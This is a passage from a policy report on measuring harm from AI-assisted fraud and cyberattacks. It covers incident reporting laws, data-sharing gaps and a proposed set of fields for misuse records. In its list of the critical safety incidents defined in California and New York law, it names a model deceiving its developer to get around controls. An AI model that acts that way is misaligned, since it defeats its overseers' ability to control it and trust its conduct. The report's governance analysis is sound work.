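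A different input can cause most of the increase from AI. SaferAI divides the increase among the inputs using logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate by half, harm triples, and the additional attempts account for ln 2 ÷ ln 3, or 63%, of the increase. This method is a convention for dividing the part of the increase that arises only because both factors rose. Across SaferAI's nine models, no factor was consistently the most important, and attempts per attacker was never the most important.

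Finally, the estimate should yield a prediction that later records could contradict, which is easiest for a single type of attack. Anterola and colleagues' numbers imply that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would raise losses from business email compromise and similar deception by about 18%. If such a model were open to everyone for a year and the losses reported to the FBI kept growing at their usual 4% or so, the assumed 15% increase in attempts would probably be too high, unless better defences had offset its effect on losses.

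## Closing the gaps in data sharing

Better data could replace many of the assumptions in the two cyberattack models. Much of that data already exists, but AI providers, insurers and police forces each hold only part of it and rarely combine what they have.

### What estimators lack

The easiest gap to close is the missing count of active accounts. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, but nobody outside the company can turn that into a rate without this count. A provider could publish it without revealing anything about a user or an investigation.

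Providers rarely know whether a banned fraudster gives up, opens a new account or moves to another model, so a count of bans doesn't measure how much harm the bans prevented.

The provider's record of a crime and the record of the victim's loss usually share no identifier, and the insurer's claim form has no field for AI use. Only the provider's files can show how far people got in blocked attempts.

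### What the law requires

Reporting duties have grown since 2024, but legislators wrote them for serious accidents and catastrophes. The EU AI Act contains two of these duties. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Act's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to report them within a set number of days.

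The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in Agarwal and Nene, 2025, *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*). It is unclear how much misuse this definition covers. A chatbot that writes a fraudster's emails has not malfunctioned, but it arguably led indirectly to the victim's loss.

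In California, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the law, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage
- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
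- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four. The governor signed its final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

US cyber-incident rules apply to the victims of attacks, not to AI companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission requires listed companies to disclose material cyberattacks. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) covers operators of services such as power and hospitals, starting on the date set in the final rule from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). State laws require firms to notify people whose personal data a breach exposed.

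| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | No duty to publish |
| EU, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident with a likely link to the system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement | National authorities or AI Office | No duty to publish |
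| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority for the 24-hour report | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services; police or another suitable authority for the 24-hour report | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |
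| SEC | Listed companies | Material cyberattack on the company | Four business days after judging it material | Anyone | The filing itself |
| CIRCIA | Critical infrastructure operators | Substantial cyberattack or ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours for a payment | CISA | Anonymised findings |

Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but a law known as the Digital Omnibus has delayed the main rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 for systems in listed uses and August 2028 for those in regulated products (Council of the EU, 2026). Article 73 is in a different chapter, so it may technically apply already. But the delayed rules include those that define which systems are high-risk, so there is probably little to report before December 2027.

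The Omnibus also gives the AI Office sole supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary. The Office will receive the serious-incident reports for those systems. Mengesha and colleagues point out that no one is required to combine the reports made under the two articles. But Article 73 requires national authorities to pass every report to the European Commission, so the Commission could publish a count.

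Both US states exempt individual reports from public-records requests. California's first summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It may well contain no incidents because the thresholds are so high. One year without a critical safety incident would rule out only a rate above about three a year.

An estimator would learn little even from a reported incident. The two states require their reporting forms to cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The forms don't have to cover losses, the number of victims, or how the developer found out. The SEC's rule calls for the nature, scope, timing and impact of an attack, but not whether the attacker used AI.

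### Why everyday misuse falls outside

In the earlier example, a fraudster uses a chatbot to take $50,000 from a pensioner. The loss is far below the American states' thresholds, the victim is not a listed company or a power plant, and a general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system under EU law. The pensioner can complain to the police or the FBI, but nobody has a duty to report the AI's part in the crime.

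SB 53's billion-dollar threshold applies to single incidents. AI-related losses reported to the FBI in 2025 totaled $893 million, so even combined they would have fallen short of it.

The EU's reporting duty also depends on what the provider knows, because the deadline in Article 73 starts when the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. A provider that bans an account and never hears of a victim has nothing to report. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York had required AI-specific incident reports or encouraged voluntary ones.

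### What companies share voluntarily

Voluntary sharing has produced useful investigations but very few estimates of misuse rates. WhatsApp gave OpenAI the lead that exposed a scam operation, and Anthropic gave Verizon records on 793 banned actors. Sharing records, as Anthropic did, is the better model for estimation because it let Verizon calculate how many techniques a typical attacker used. But the records covered only accounts that Anthropic had already caught and documented. When companies exchange leads, they choose the cases that look most serious, so a larger exchange would still not show how common misuse is.

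Sharing through government has been slow. In its AI Action Plan, the US government recommended a centre where companies would exchange information on AI threats to critical infrastructure, but Trout and colleagues report that the effort appears to have stalled. Congress has also repeatedly let the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act lapse. That law protects companies from some lawsuits when they share signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious server. A company's lawyers will be reluctant to approve a permanent exchange if the protection could lapse again.

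California has opened a confidential portal for reports from developers and the public, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Developers may also report incidents involving models below the law's size threshold, but they have little to gain from this except perhaps goodwill with the regulator.

Insurers have pooled data on cyber claims through a company called CyberAcuView, and Trout and colleagues want them to do the same for AI incidents. Some large brokers have started collecting data. But AI cover is a new product, and insurers have usually kept data to themselves when they thought it gave them an advantage in pricing new products.

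### What companies tell their investors

Securities filings could in principle fill part of the gap, because US-listed companies must disclose material risks and can be liable for misleading statements. Allmendinger and colleagues tested this using 9,001 AI incidents since 2016 and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or used the systems involved. Language models sorted both into 24 types of risk, and agreed closely with a human on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages from filings. 1,901 of the incidents had filings from both before and after the event.

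| Did the company's filings mention this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both before and after | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

The test was lenient because a general warning that AI might produce harmful content could count as a mention, even if it didn't refer to the incident.

Companies never mentioned the risk in their filings for 42% of incidents involving fraud, scams and manipulation. Allmendinger and colleagues had expected more disclosure, because this risk seems likely to cost companies money. Their explanation is that in most of these cases someone outside the company misused the system, for example to run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook. The victims bear the loss, and US law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post.

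Disclosure is improving. The share of all incidents with no disclosed risk type fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, which is some evidence that disclosure can change behaviour.

However, better compliance would not solve two problems with using the filings to estimate misuse. First, about three quarters of the 9,001 incidents involved no company registered with the SEC. The study therefore leaves out OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Second, companies that warn of fraud in their filings don't report how many frauds occurred. The mining rule used counts of violations and accidents, which are much closer to what an estimator needs.

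### Reasons to withhold data, and possible remedies

Chatbot conversations can contain medical details, passwords and the names of third parties, and most users have done nothing wrong. Privacy is therefore a strong reason not to release conversations, but a weak reason to withhold totals, because a provider can publish how many conversations it sampled and how many involved fraud without quoting any of them. Very small counts can still identify someone, so a provider could merge rare categories or release them later.

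Linking records to losses is harder, because it requires details such as payment addresses and phone numbers. A trusted intermediary could do the matching. The provider and the police would each convert these details into codes using the same secret key, and the intermediary would see only which codes matched. Without the key, someone could work out which phone number each code stands for, because there are few enough phone numbers to encode them all.

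Suppose a provider has banned 500 fraud gangs, and 120 of them match complaints with $36 million in losses. The $36 million is a minimum for the losses caused by gangs known to use AI, because many victims don't complain and some gangs will have used details the provider never saw. Some of those frauds would have succeeded without AI, so the figure does not yet measure the loss due to AI.

**Liability.** When a company reports misuse, victims may be able to use the report to sue it. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped clients bury damaging information to protect them from lawsuits. The European Commission tries to reassure companies by stating in its template for general-purpose models that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal notes. California exempts reports from public-records requests, which keeps them from journalists but does not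 by itself stop a court from ordering the company to produce them. CIRCIA goes further and bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits. That seems better for a database meant for learning, provided it protects only the report and victims can still obtain the underlying facts in other ways.

Employees and outside testers who report dangers may also need protection. SB 53 protects some of these employees but not the outside organisations that evaluate models, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. An evaluator that reports a problem can lose its contract and access to the model.

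Competition can discourage providers from sharing data, because a provider that looks harder for misuse will find more and may seem worse than its rivals. Suppose two providers each have 100 fraudulent conversations per million, and one detects 80 while the other detects 20. If both publish their counts, the more careful provider appears four times as dangerous. An auditor could correct for this difference by applying the same detector to a random sample of conversations from each provider. Until then, an intermediary could publish only the combined figure.

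Insurers have a weaker case for secrecy. Trout and colleagues note that US antitrust law already allows insurers to pool claims data, and they argue that old claims data quickly loses its value because AI changes so fast. If they are right, an insurer gives up little by sharing last year's claims.

Sharing data could help attackers if it revealed which signals led to a ban or which flaws a company has not yet fixed. Those details should stay with investigators and auditors. A quarterly count of fraud campaigns, published with a six-month delay, would reveal almost nothing about current defences and would still be recent enough for a yearly estimate.

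Whether data sharing needs a mandate depends on the kind of data. Trout and colleagues doubt that a voluntary system will persuade developers to share near misses that could hurt their reputation. Experience in aviation suggests that it can for some reports. Pilots and controllers send accounts of their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. Because they choose what to send, researchers can use the reports to learn how mistakes happen but not how often. A similar intermediary could collect voluntary reports of blocked attempts at AI misuse. Denominators and random samples probably require a legal duty or a condition in a contract, because the companies with the worst figures would be the first to opt out of a voluntary system.

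### What anaesthetists learned from pooled claims

The best-known case of pooled claims changing practice comes from anaesthesia. In the mid-1980s, the American Society of Anesthesiologists began the Closed Claims Project, in which malpractice insurers let anaesthetists read the files of finished cases and record each one on a standard form. Any one hospital saw too few serious anaesthesia injuries to notice a pattern, but by pooling the files, the reviewers found that breathing problems were the largest source of serious harm. They judged that better monitoring of patients' oxygen and carbon dioxide could have prevented many of the injuries, and both became standard to monitor.

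Trout and colleagues credit the project with helping to sharply reduce deaths and making insurance easier to get. Its effect on deaths is hard to prove. Cheney and colleagues, who worked on the project, analysed its claims in 2006 and found that the share involving death or brain damage had fallen steadily since 1975. The fall seemed unrelated to the spread of the new monitors, although injuries from breathing problems did become a smaller part of the total after the monitors arrived. The pooled data clearly identified what was going wrong, but other improvements in care may have saved many of the lives.

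The project's files also don't include the number of operations that took place without a claim, so they can't be used to calculate the risk per operation. A similar pool of AI misuse cases would help investigators see which kinds of AI assistance matter most, but it wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about how often misuse occurs.

AI misuse is also harder to study than malpractice in an operating theatre. An insurer's file on a surgical injury covers the patient, the doctor and the equipment. In a fraud case, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, and the AI provider may never learn that there was a victim. Malpractice claims can take years to close, which is acceptable because human physiology stays the same, but several generations of AI models would be released in that time. Criminals also change their methods when someone publishes how to stop them, so a safeguard that worked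 on past cases can fail on later ones.

### A minimum record

Trout and colleagues list what a full AI incident database should hold, including the type of system, the type of harm, estimated losses, root causes and forensic data. Their list suits insurers who want to know why a system failed. Estimating misuse requires more fields, mainly on how the case came to light and what the attacker could have done without AI. The ten fields below would be a reasonable minimum.

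| Field | Who can fill it in | Estimate it improves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Coded identifiers for the attacker or campaign | Providers, police, insurers | Removes double counting and allows estimates from overlapping lists |
| 2. Dates of the event, its discovery and the report | All | Trends, corrected for late reports |
| 3. Type of misuse and the unit counted (account, campaign or attempt) | All | Attempts per year |
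| 4. Number of accounts or conversations checked, and how they were chosen | Providers | Rate of misuse |
| 5. How the case was found, and any change in the detector | Providers, security firms | Separates a rise in misuse from better detection |
| 6. AI use: confirmed, suspected, none found or not examined | All | Share of attacks that used AI |
| 7. What AI did, and the attacker's results without it, if known | Providers, investigators | Uplift |
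| 8. Stage reached and what stopped the attempt | Providers, investigators | Probability of success, and the value of blocked attempts |
| 9. Loss by type, with "unknown" kept separate from zero | Insurers, police, victims | Harm per success |
| 10. Victim's country and size | Insurers, police | Scaling to other populations |

Field 4 covers a reporting period rather than a single case, so a provider would fill it in once a quarter. No organisation could complete all ten fields for most cases, but the identifiers in field 1 would let an intermediary combine a provider's answers with an insurer's.

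The last option in field 6 matters a lot. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 fraud claims, and its adjusters looked for AI use in 200 of them and found it in 80. A form with only "yes" and "no" would show AI use in 8% of claims. The share is 40% among the examined claims, and could be from 8% to 88% among all 1,000. If the insurer had picked the 200 at random, the estimate for all claims would be 40%, with a 95% interval of roughly 33% to 47%. Examining a random sample thoroughly is therefore more useful than adding a box to every form, and it takes adjusters less time.

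Some reviewers of Trout and colleagues' report warned that a form detailed enough to be useful might burden the people who complete it, especially as many industries already have reporting systems. Adding fields to existing forms would be easier than creating a new one. The European Commission has drafted a template for Article 73 reports and wants it to align with the OECD's common reporting framework. New York's new office can make rules and may include any information it considers relevant to model safety in its yearly report, so it may be able to ask for several of these fields without a new law. These changes would still cover only the rare incidents that trigger a report. For ordinary fraud, the obvious places to start are the FBI's complaint form and insurers' claim files. The AI label on the FBI's form could distinguish a victim's suspicion that AI was used from evidence that it was.
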